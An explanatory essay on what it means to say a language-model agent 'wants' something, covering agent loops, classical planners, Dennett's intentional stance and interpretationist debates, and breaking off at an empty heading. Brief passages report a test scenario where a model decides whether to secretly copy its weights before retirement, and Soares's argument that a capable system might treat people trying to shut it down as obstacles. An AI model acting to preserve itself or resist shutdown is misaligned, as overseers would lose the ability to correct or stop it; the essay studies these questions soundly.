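# What it means to say that an AI system "wants" something: goals, plans and behaviour in language-model agents

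## What is a generated plan, and what is an instrumental goal in it?

Goal attribution means saying that a system has a goal in order to explain or predict what it does. People constantly do this with one another, with chess programs and thermostats when it is convenient, and now with AI systems built on language models, which can write a plan in ordinary prose and then carry it out. If a plan contains a sentence like "I need to find the invoice", a reader easily concludes that the system wants the invoice. Whether that is correct depends partly on what "wants" means, which philosophers dispute. It also depends on where the sentence came from and what happened because of it, and knowing how the system was built helps to answer those questions.

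### From text to action

A language model is a trained neural network that takes a text and produces a probability for each possible next token, usually a word or a fragment of one. To generate a reply, software converts the text into tokens, picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text. The procedure is the same for plans as for any other text. The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in stages. Developers first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Further training then rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. If someone asks the trained model for help with a trip, it draws on what it has learned about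 geography and transport to produce an itinerary. A generated plan is text of this kind, which sets out steps towards an outcome.

Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The same report gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without such reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, tried a pencil and a candle, and then answered correctly. How faithfully such text reflects the process that produced the answer is a separate question.

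A generated plan is still only text. An agent is a language model placed in a software loop, called a scaffold, that lets it act, see the result and act again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command on the user's computer. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user, which may report that the work is complete or ask a question.

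Codex resends the accumulated history, including earlier reasoning, with every request because the server keeps no state between requests. Any task-specific information that connects step forty to step three must therefore be in that history, or in the shorter substitute that the software makes when the history grows too long. The history can include the plan, which the model revises by calling "update_plan", a tool that Codex provides, much as it would call another tool to run a command.

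*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formalised the pattern of alternating thought and action. At step *t* the agent has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, made up of everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy, π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*), gives the probability of each action in that context. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action in *L* is called a "thought". A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is added to the context, which becomes (*c<sub>t</sub>*, thought), and the next action depends on this new context. The agent's history is then an instruction followed by rounds of thought, action and observation.

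Thoughts made a modest difference in the question-answering tests. On HotpotQA, where an answer may need several Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM-540B model got 27.4% of the questions right when its worked examples included thoughts and 25.7% when they didn't. On a fact-checking test the figures were 60.9% and 58.9%. These results fit the idea that text with no outside effect of its own can alter what an agent does next, but they also show that the agent did nearly as well without any written reasoning.

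### Preconditions and subgoals

Planning programs are decades older than language models, and they are useful for learning what a subgoal is because a programmer can inspect how they work. In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, whose main technique they called means-ends analysis. They introduced the technique with the reasoning of a parent who says, "I want to take my son to nursery school." The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car changes distance, but the car won't start. It needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries. The parent then says, "I want the repair shop to put in a new battery", using "want" for a subgoal as well as for the original goal. The shop doesn't know the battery is needed, so the parent next needs a telephone.

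GPS mechanises the argument with three types of goal: transforming one object into another, reducing a particular difference between two objects, and applying a particular operator. An operator is anything that turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Given the goal of transforming *a* into *b*, the program compares them, finds a difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. It then looks for an operator that affects that kind of difference and sets up the goal of applying it. If the operator can't be applied to *a*, the program sets up the goal of transforming *a* into something the operator can be applied to, and repeats the routine for that new goal.

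Newell, Shaw and Simon did not think that all problem solving works like this. They noted that no chess or draughts program of the time made essential use of subgoals. A program can therefore play towards checkmate without setting any intermediate goals, so purposeful-looking play does not prove that there is a hierarchy of aims behind it.

The Stanford Research Institute's robot planner, described in *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), made the requirements for an action explicit. Each operator has a name, preconditions that must hold before it applies, and effects, which are statements to add to or delete from the program's model of the world. A robot can push a box from a location only if both are there. If the robot is somewhere else, the planner faces the subproblem of producing a situation in which pushing is possible, and an operator for moving the robot solves it. *STRIPS* distinguishes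 an operator, which changes the planner's model when applied, from its associated routine, which moves the robot when executed. The distinction between a thought and a tool call in a language-model agent is similar.

Spector, in *Planning*, a set of teaching slides, boils the method down to a procedure with a stack, a list in which the program always deals with the top entry:

- If the top entry is a goal that already holds, remove it.
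- If it is a goal that does not hold, find an operator that would make it true, put that operator on the stack and put the operator's preconditions on top of it.
- If it is an operator, apply it to the model of the world and write it into the plan.

In such a program, "subgoal" means exactly an unmet condition that is on the stack because an operator below it requires it. The terms "final goal" and "instrumental goal" generalise this idea. A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake, within the description in use. An instrumental goal is an outcome it pursues because that helps bring about another. The idea is very old, and Spector notes that Newell and Simon traced means-ends analysis back to Aristotle.

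Language models can now produce plans in the classical sense. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one satisfying the goal, such as loading a package in Paris, driving to London and unloading it. The researchers gave models 360 new tasks written in a formal planning language and checked every answer with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best classical planner tested, and still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string. The plans that passed have real means-end structure, in the sense that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. But language models don't guarantee this. The researchers discarded the plans that failed the check, and most plans that models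 write in prose are never checked this way.

### A ticket to Leeds

Suppose that an office manager tells an agent to get a colleague, Maya, to a ten o'clock meeting in Leeds on Thursday. The agent can search the web, fill in forms and send messages. It finds a train and writes:

> The 7.40 arrives at 9.35, which leaves time to reach the office. Maya needs a ticket for it. The booking site requires payment up front. I need the card details, so I will ask for them.

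Then it sends the manager a message asking for a card. A STRIPS planner would arrive at the same request by working backwards from the goal. Maya is not in Leeds, and riding the train would put her there, but riding requires a ticket. Buying a ticket requires payment, and paying requires card details. Nobody has supplied those, but the agent can ask for them at once.

| Outcome | What it is for | Role in this description |
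|---|---|---|
| Maya is at the meeting | Nothing further in the instruction | Final goal |
| Maya is on the 7.40 train | Reaching the meeting | Instrumental goal |
| Maya has a ticket | Boarding the train | Instrumental goal |
| The booking site has received payment | Getting the ticket | Instrumental goal |
| The agent has card details | Making the payment | Instrumental goal |

The prose does not list preconditions separately, so the reader has to infer the links from small words ("for it", "so") and from knowing how trains work. The links can also be wrong. The firm may have an account with the railway and need no card, in which case the plan contains an instrumental goal that serves no purpose. The card matters only as one way to get the ticket. If the planner's model of the world had included a return ticket for Maya from the start, Spector's procedure would have found the ticket condition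 satisfied, removed it, and never put payment or the card on the stack. The agent might learn of such a ticket only later, from the manager's reply, and one would have to test whether it would then drop its request.

The label "final" depends on where the description begins. Maya is going to the meeting to sign a contract, and the firm wants the contract for the income, so from the firm's side her presence in Leeds is one more instrumental goal. If the agent hands the booking to a second agent with only the instruction to buy a ticket for the 7.40, the ticket is the final goal of that second agent's task. The old programs also treat final and instrumental goals alike. In Spector's procedure, the original goal and the preconditions sit on one stack, and the original differs only in having been there at the start. So when we call the meeting the agent's final goal, we are saying where the instruction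 stopped, which doesn't show that the agent values meetings.

### What "I need the card" tells a reader

Someone who reads that line and says that the agent wants the card could mean that the text mentions getting the card as a goal, that the agent's behaviour is organised around getting it, or that something in the system functions as a desire for it. These claims require different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

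Careful reading is enough to settle what the text mentions. "I need the card" can state a requirement, that this site will not release a ticket without one, which would be true even if nobody cared about Maya's journey. In a message to the manager, the same words are a request, and a person may act on them. As a thought in the sense of Yao and colleagues, they only change the context. The first person is also weak evidence, because Yao and colleagues prompted their model with worked examples in which people had typed out the thoughts, including the pattern "I need to search x, find y, then find z". The phrase "I need" was therefore in the prompt before the model wrote anything. A model with no tools could also write the line about the card if someone asked it for a travel plan or a scene in a novel, and nothing would happen as a result.

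The claim about behaviour covers more than any single line. It implies that the agent will ask for the card, try something else if no answer comes, use the details to buy the ticket when they arrive, and then stop asking. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, adopt a definition of this kind, on which a system has certain goals if attributing them helps predict its behavioural tendencies. They also argue that what a model writes about a situation is a poor guide to what an agent built on it would do there. A typical test question describes a dilemma in a few sentences and offers a choice of answers. In one of their illustrations, a model reads that its weights are due for retirement and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually in that position would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email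 about a new model version, and would have to work out for itself whether any of it mattered. A scaffold would also turn its outputs into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question open.

Their argument applies less strongly to the line about the card than to a questionnaire answer, because the agent wrote the line in the middle of the task, with the booking site in its context and the means to act on it. But what an agent writes can still differ from what it does. Yao and colleagues found that their agents sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions, and an agent stuck like that could keep writing that it needs the card without getting any closer to a ticket. The agents whose examples contained no thoughts still searched for information and used what they found, so behaviour can also be organised around an outcome that the text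 never mentions as a goal.

GPS shows what a clear case of machinery that functions as a desire would look like. A stored goal selects the method, the method sets up further goals, and a programmer can point to each of them in memory. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody wrote such an entry for the card into them. Experiments have to determine whether some pattern in the model's activity plays a similar role. Even if they found one, people could still disagree about whether it should be called a desire. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a problem exists whenever a problem solver "desires some outcome" that it does not know how to attain, and then turned directly to the heuristics.

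## What does "wants" mean if nothing is assumed about inner states?

A person who says that the agent wants Maya's ticket may mean only that this is a useful way to predict what it will do next. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* describes this practice of explaining and predicting a model's behaviour by saying what it wants or intends, while assuming nothing about whether it has a mind. Other speakers mean more. They may mean that the agent's behaviour really is organised around the ticket, that desiring is nothing more than behaving in this way, or that some state inside the system plays the role a desire plays in a person. Only the last claim assumes anything about the system's internal workings, and none of these claims implies that the agent feels anything.

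### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" that one can take towards a system. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physical stance, by tracing the currents in its circuits and applying the laws of physics, but no opponent could do this during a game. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the circuits and assumes that the machine does what its makers built it to do, and so expects a legal move and probably a good one. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the machine as a rational agent that wants to win, considers what the machine can tell from the board, and predicts that it will take an undefended bishop.

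The intentional stance can predict a system's behaviour even when the system contains no matching goal. An opponent of a 1959 chess program that had no subgoals might still have done well by asking which piece the program wanted to capture.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a guide to Dennett's chapter "True Believers", explains which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. We assume it believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. We also assume it desires whatever it believes is good for it, and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. Desires of the second kind are instrumental goals. For example, suppose someone knew only that the office manager's agent had to get Maya to Leeds and had just loaded a booking page that required payment up front. They could attribute to the agent a desire for card details,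 and then predict its message to the manager without reading any of its plan.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that chatbots call for the same treatment. From the design stance, we can predict that a model trained to converse will give a fitting reply, but not which reply. If a model were trained on a language we can't read, we would still expect appropriate answers without knowing what they would be. As an informal test, Frankish questioned ChatGPT 3.5 about Balzac. It replied that the novelist married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and when Frankish asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it answered no. Someone could have predicted the second answer by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. Frankish nevertheless concludes that, even on a generous interpretation, these models have a limited range of mental states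 and perform only one type of intentional action.

### Useful fiction or real pattern?

Dennett argues that the chess computer's desire to win is more than a useful fiction. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle in a human town. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears this predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only with an enormous amount of calculation. The husband could have taken another road or gone to another shop and still brought the wine. The Martians would see these alternatives only as different sequences of particle movements, while someone who considers what the husband wants can see that they are all ways of bringing wine home.

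In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained that such a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing, even if that description gets details wrong and nobody has thought of it yet. An agent's log might contain a thousand actions. If "it is trying to get Maya to Leeds by ten", together with some facts about the websites and a short list of exceptions, accounts for most of the log, the pattern is in the log regardless of who reads it.

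Dennett called himself a mild realist about belief and desire. He allowed that where a system's rationality breaks down, there may be no fact about exactly which desires it has. He also distinguished the claim that there is a pattern in behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him as saying that the pattern in behaviour is "confirmed beyond skepticism", while the existence of a matching pattern in the brain remains open to doubt.

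Dennett wasn't a behaviourist, though his view can sound like behaviourism. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with it, wanted to explain behaviour by its history of reinforcement, without talk of beliefs and desires. Dennett attacked that programme in his essay "Skinner Skinned", and his own theory relies on the vocabulary Skinner wanted to drop. He also didn't try to translate each desire into a fixed list of actions. A thirsty animal that knows where the water is will go there, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting beside it, so we can't predict behaviour from a desire without adding beliefs. Dennett was also interested in what goes on inside. He thought that once the intentional strategy works on some object, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations and find out how the machinery produces the behaviour, but he denied that we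 have to find those states first.

### Behavioural and functional wanting

"Wants" has two senses, which correspond to two kinds of theory about beliefs and desires. Frankish calls theories like Dennett's "shallow", because they treat beliefs and desires as dispositions of a whole system, rather like character traits. "Deep" theories treat them as internal states that represent the world, enter into reasoning and cause what the system does.

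In the behavioural sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nate Soares's definition of wanting is of this kind, and researchers have tried to measure such wanting numerically. In the functional sense, a system wants an outcome if some state in it plays the causal role of a desire. Very roughly, that state lasts while the outcome is missing, combines with information about the world to select actions, and stops selecting them once the outcome occurs. The state can be made of anything and needn't come with any feeling.

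A system can meet one sense of "wants" without meeting the other. The General Problem Solver stores its goals in memory. If its list of operators were deleted, it would still hold the goal and compare it with the present situation, but it would never achieve anything. It would have at least part of what the functional sense requires and nothing of what the behavioural sense requires. An organism may meet only the behavioural sense. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that bacteria and ants may represent their surroundings only implicitly, in the way they are put together, and a bacterium could keep reaching food without any separate state that stands for food.

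A functional claim about a language model needs evidence from inside the network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) says that one use of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, might be to learn a system's goals and plans by examining the processes themselves. A behavioural claim needs only evidence of what the system does in enough different situations.

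### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that having a desire consists in showing a certain pattern of behaviour. Dennett wrote that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, the behavioural sense of wanting is the ordinary sense, provided it also takes beliefs into account.

Interpretationists differ in what they emphasise. Dennett emphasised successful prediction, while Donald Davidson asked whether one can make sense of a creature as largely rational and largely right about the world. David Lewis asked how one could work out what a person believes and wants from all the physical facts about him, and relied on similar assumptions of rationality. But Lewis also took beliefs and desires to be inner states with causal roles, so Frankish counts him among the deep theorists.

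Some such constraint is necessary, because beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a pair of definitions by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that make this plain. They amount to this:

- Someone desires *P* if they are inclined to do what would generally bring *P* about, supposing that their beliefs are correct.
- Someone believes *P* if they are inclined to do what would generally get them what they desire, supposing that *P* and the rest of their beliefs are correct.

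The definitions of "wants" and "believes" each rely on the other, so a single act fits many combinations of wants and beliefs. The message asking for a card is consistent with an agent that wants to pay for a ticket and believes it needs a card. It is equally consistent with an agent that wants a refusal and believes the manager never gives out card details. Only more behaviour can distinguish the two. If the details arrive and the agent buys the ticket, the second reading needs many extra assumptions to explain the purchase.

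Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), give three criteria for when attitudes explain behaviour well. The explanation should predict accurately, apply in many circumstances that can be specified independently, and make its predictions easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to fall does badly on the second criterion, because our only evidence that the apple wants to fall is that it falls. A person's desire for coffee is a good explanation because it lets us predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want some again tomorrow, which nobody could work out from atomic physics in any reasonable time.

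They then apply the criteria to language models. If a model is told that Lu is a professor of French history and asked what Lu is like, it may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The training data, the prediction objective and the learned weights correctly explain this reply, but that explanation is useless for predicting the next one. It is much easier to predict the next reply by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such people. This can still work when the model gives a false answer. If it invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can still predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were radically inconsistent, attributing beliefs to it would not help predict them, and interpretationists would then say that it has no beliefs at all.

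Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists can draw this conclusion, but they don't claim to prove that interpretationism is true. They also point out that the conclusion implies little about intelligence, since on many views spiders and fish have desires. A larger gap is that the example of Lu concerns belief rather than desire. Consistent answers about Lu are good evidence that the model keeps track of something, but they don't show what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve.

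### What a language model would have to do

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue at length that language models represent the world, but they say this isn't enough for desire. On the interpretationist account, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote. To have desires, a model therefore needs stable dispositions to act, and its various outputs should be interpretable as different means to the same end.

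One objection is that a model only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models now control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have desires. They also cite experiments in which models played games of social cooperation. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, GPT-3 tended to make a higher offer as proposer, while GPT-4's offer stayed the same. GPT-3's change suggests some strategic adjustment, but it could have other explanations, since the earlier round was part of the text that the model's next output depended on.

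Coding agents are better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code across several files, and try again when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes certain things about the code and wants to satisfy the user's specification, but Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: a user supplies the goal, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training seems to produce a mix of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt and have no clear order of priority.

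The patchwork is the most serious of these complications because it bears on whether a single goal explains the behaviour at all. Getting a goal from someone else is less of a problem, since people also take on goals from their employers, and an accountant told to finish an audit may still want to finish it. Starting afresh limits how long a desire lasts, but less so if a scaffold keeps notes between sessions.

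Instability poses the same threat. A small change in wording can produce very different behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious problem for attributing a psychology to language models. They sketch two replies. The first is that each session may create a different agent, so that one agent wants to beat you at chess and another, the next day, wants to write you a poem. Simon Goldstein defends such a view in a comment on pauldfr's Substack, assigning beliefs and desires to agents roughly one conversation at a time. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different outputs, some of which don't express what the model believes.

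Both replies have problems. If every change of behaviour marks a new agent, no amount of instability could count against the theory, so the first reply also needs evidence that each agent is stable within its own session. The second reply, that the system wants to please the user, is informative only if we can say beforehand what would please the user. Otherwise it explains no more than saying that an apple falls because it wants to fall.

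They therefore reach only a tentative conclusion about desire, and call for experiments that vary the prompt and check whether the model's plans persist. *AI Wellbeing*, which Goldstein wrote with a different co-author, concludes more confidently that almost all the theories of belief and desire it surveys suggest that language agents can have both. The conclusions may differ partly because a chatbot answering a question gives an interpreter less evidence than an agent working on a task.

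Goldstein and Levinstein expect the functional question to be easier to settle in the end, because researchers can inspect every internal state of a model, which they can't do with a human brain. But instability would matter there too, because a representation that steers behaviour under one prompt but not another would be a doubtful candidate for a desire.

### Quasi-desires

David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems we converse with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He uses these terms so that he can discuss such systems without first deciding whether interpretationism is true. A system quasi-believes something if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as believing it, given an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour, and quasi-desires something if it can be interpreted, in the same way, as desiring it (quoted in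 Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

Interpretationists use the same condition to define belief and desire, whereas Chalmers uses it only to define the new terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". Most philosophers, he says, don't think that the right behaviour is enough for belief, but they can accept his definition because it makes no claim about belief. The new terms also keep much of the predictive value of the ordinary ones. If a model quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer, and quasi-believes that a certain solution is the most helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution. A programmer can therefore investigate whether an agent "thinks" it is writing for Linux or for Windows without first settling whether it has beliefs.

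Chalmers acknowledges that, under this stipulation, even simple systems have quasi-desires. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the flat. Congdon objects that the concept is too minimal to capture what is distinctive about language models, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He also thinks that many quasi-desires are too fragile to deserve the name, because they reverse at once when the model is told to play a villain. He would rather call these context-dependent predictions than psychological states.

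Chalmers answers worries about inconsistency by saying that a model's behaviour needs only a consistent core for us to interpret it. Where the behaviour is too erratic, the model lacks the quasi-desire. This is reasonable as a definition, but anyone who says a model "wants" something still has to find out where the consistent behaviour ends.

A related objection is that the prefix is misleading. "Quasi-desire" sounds like a weaker form of human desire, so readers may assume that everything that usually comes with a human desire comes with it too. A person who wants to protect the company's data on Monday will usually still want to on Tuesday, when the request comes in a different format, but a model may not. Critics say that "quasi-" hides such differences, and that one should track them context by context. In defence of the term, its definition doesn't justify these extra assumptions, and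 "wants" without the prefix would encourage them even more. But while the term means that a system has a quasi-desire whatever else is true of it, people can easily take it to mean that the system has only a quasi-desire and no real one, which the definition neither implies nor rules out.

### A machine that looks everything up

In a 1981 paper, Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation of up to, say, an hour. When the person types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line from it. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. The machine could also seem to want things. If the programmers chose conversations in which the machine's side keeps steering toward the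 subject of a loan, it would pursue a loan persistently, but nothing inside it would correspond to that aim except lines on a list.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if each line allowed only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10<sup>30</sup> conversations of thirty lines. But Block's argument is about what our concepts require, so a machine that can't be built can still be a counterexample to a definition.

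Lederman and Mahowald consider a person whom ELIZA fools for an hour. They say this person would be wrong to credit ELIZA with beliefs and desires, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes. And since no one could read 10<sup>30</sup> conversations to predict the next line, by their own criterion of tractability it would seem better to say that the machine wants a loan.

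An interpretationist can accept this result or add a condition about the system's internal workings. Accepting it is odd if "wants" is supposed to describe a mind, but much less odd in the behavioural sense, where the statement correctly predicts another request for money. The functional sense excludes the machine because it has no lasting state that represents the loan and selects the replies.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe good evidence that language models needn't be like Block's machine. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers also left all games with one of the four possible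 opening moves out of the training, and the network played just as well after that opening, which a stored list of games could not do. The probes found something closer to a belief than to a desire. They give evidence about the network's record of the board, but leave open whether anything in the network works as an aim.

### The thermostat

If behaviour is enough for wanting, a thermostat seems to want the room to be at 20 degrees, and many people take that as a reason to reject the account. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has a few beliefs and desires, but not that they are about rooms or heat, because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected differently. As Frankish puts it, the thermostat believes only that "the something is too something".

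Unlike a simple thermostat, one with a camera and several ways of sensing and changing the temperature would respond to the difference if someone moved it to a water tank. Its states fit a particular environment, so it makes sense to describe its aims in more detail. Dennett thought there was "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to us.

Frankish mentions another of Dennett's rules, that we should take up the intentional stance only when it gives predictive power that the other stances can't feasibly provide. A thermostat hardly meets this condition, because anyone who has read the instruction leaflet can predict its behaviour completely without saying that it "wants the room warmer". But for a chess computer or a coding agent, knowing what the designers intended isn't enough to predict most of the behaviour.

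These replies don't entirely exclude the thermostat, and perhaps nothing should, but they show why saying only that a system wants something is so uninformative. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat runs the heating for longer but can't close it, and it can't deal with any other kind of obstacle. An agent that wanted Maya's ticket in any interesting sense would respond to a rejected card by trying again, looking for another seller or asking the manager about an account. It is more useful to say which obstacles a system can get round, and "wants" is shorthand for that.

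### Do the words in a plan mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. They argue that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that the models' outputs are therefore meaningless.

They defend the first premise with an example of ambiguity. Sita looks up and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her listeners take her to mean the equipment. So her intention helps to fix what "bat" meant. They then extend the point to language in general. Sounds and marks could belong to any number of possible languages, and a speaker's intentions help to settle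 which conventions are in force. For the second premise, they point to the models' training on text alone, which they say provides no information about the things words refer to, and to how the models process information.

A generated plan might include the sentence "I need the card details", which could be about a payment card or a railcard. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, unless the sentence takes its meaning from the user's request, there is no fact about which card it refers to, so nobody could infer from it that the agent wants the payment card.

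Lederman and Mahowald accept something close to the first premise but reason in the opposite direction. Models can invent names, such as a new name for Robespierre, and these names appear to refer. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention, so they conclude that we have some evidence that models have intentions. Both pairs link meaning to intention, but they disagree about whether it is more certain that the new names mean something or that the models intend nothing. Lederman and Mahowald also allow that most of a model's text could have meaning without the model intending anything. The text would inherit its meaning from the human writing in the training data, as a photocopy inherits the meaning of the original page.

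The behavioural sense of wanting still applies even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. If the agent puts the manager's reply into the payment form and a ticket arrives, it has overcome an obstacle to getting the ticket, whether or not its sentence literally meant anything. An interpretationist would add that how the agent uses the number is good evidence of which card it wanted.

### Arguments that try to debunk desire

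*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the wider dispute as one between people who credit models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two of the second group's strategies and finds neither decisive.

One argument against crediting a model with a capacity is that its successes aren't robust. If the model had the capacity, it would succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. It fails at some of them, so the capacity probably doesn't explain its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive words as larger fragments and don't have direct access to the letters, which makes the error more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.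 People also make systematic errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

This is a fair reply when the claim is about reasoning or knowledge, where one can separate a competence from its display. It works less well for wanting in the behavioural sense, which means bringing about the outcome in varied conditions. A system that gives up whenever someone rewords the request therefore wants the outcome less, or only within a narrow range of conditions. A defender who says that the goal was present all along and something interfered is making a functional claim, which needs some evidence from inside the system.

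The other strategy appeals to the origins of the model's behaviour. It holds that talk of beliefs and desires is superfluous because the model is "just predicting the next token", or just multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues say this succeeds only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better, and they doubt both. We don't usually think that an account of someone's neurons rules out her having wanted a coffee. And "it is predicting the next token" fits every possible output equally well, so it doesn't help to anticipate what a given model will do.

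Some writers make the stronger claim that a model's history rules out the mental state altogether. Emily Bender and co-authors argued in 2021 that text from a language model has no communicative intent, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that models may have learned to represent people's intentions anyway, particularly when developers train them further on human preferences. That is plausible, but it answers only part of the objection, because a model could represent what a reader wants without wanting anything itself, just as a biographer can know her subject's ambitions without sharing them. The reply also doesn't directly address Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who say that their point about ambiguity is distinct from Bender's about contact with the world.

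Grzankowski and colleagues conclude in favour of a view they call modest inflationism. They hold that people may ascribe beliefs and desires to language models where some plausible and undemanding account of those states applies, as long as they make clear which account they mean. They recommend more caution about consciousness. Their main example of such an account is Jerry Fodor's, on which a desire is an internal state with the right content and the right causal powers. This is the functional sense of "wants", so ascribing a desire to a model on this account depends on finding such a state, and rebutting the arguments against desire in language models doesn't show that one exists.

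## Does a system that plans well towards an outcome want that outcome?

The behavioural sense of wanting requires no particular machinery inside a system, so any system good enough at bringing about difficult outcomes might seem to qualify. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made roughly this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in November 2023. Language models were then poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of having desires. Some people were asking when those who had expected AI "agents" would change their minds. Soares (2023) answered that the models' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact.

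### Soares's argument

Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But suppose it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. We might then start talking about its goals, without claiming to know how it worked. Soares takes this example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague, to illustrate the behavioural sense of wanting, which the post calls wanting "in the behaviorist sense". The argument from long tasks to wanting then goes as follows:

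1. To succeed at a long task in the real world, a system must reach a particular outcome despite obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that wanders off to a new target at each obstacle will not reliably reach the outcome it started with.
3. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks keeps returning to some target despite obstacles.
4. Wanting something, in the behaviourist sense, is returning to it despite obstacles.
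5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants something.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. If a system could write out its whole plan in advance, it could follow the plan and would never have to find its way back to the target. Soares had argued in an earlier comment that large tasks don't allow this. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would have to include a next step for every possible result, and there would soon be too many branches to write down, so the biologist needs to be able to replan.

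Soares admits that the point seems almost tautological, and it is hard to reject once one accepts the definition. But the conclusion is weak, because it establishes only that the system wants something, not what it wants, how long it will want it or who chose that goal.

Soares therefore adds a second claim, that the target a system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to have as many surviving descendants as possible. The later invention of birth control showed that people had been pursuing things like good food and company, which used to go along with having descendants. Soares expects AI systems to end up with a similar mix of substitute goals. If such a system is also very good at getting round obstacles, people who try to shut it down are another obstacle. Soares says he gives even less argument for this second claim in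 the post than for the first, although it is the one that makes the conclusion alarming.

### Christiano's reply

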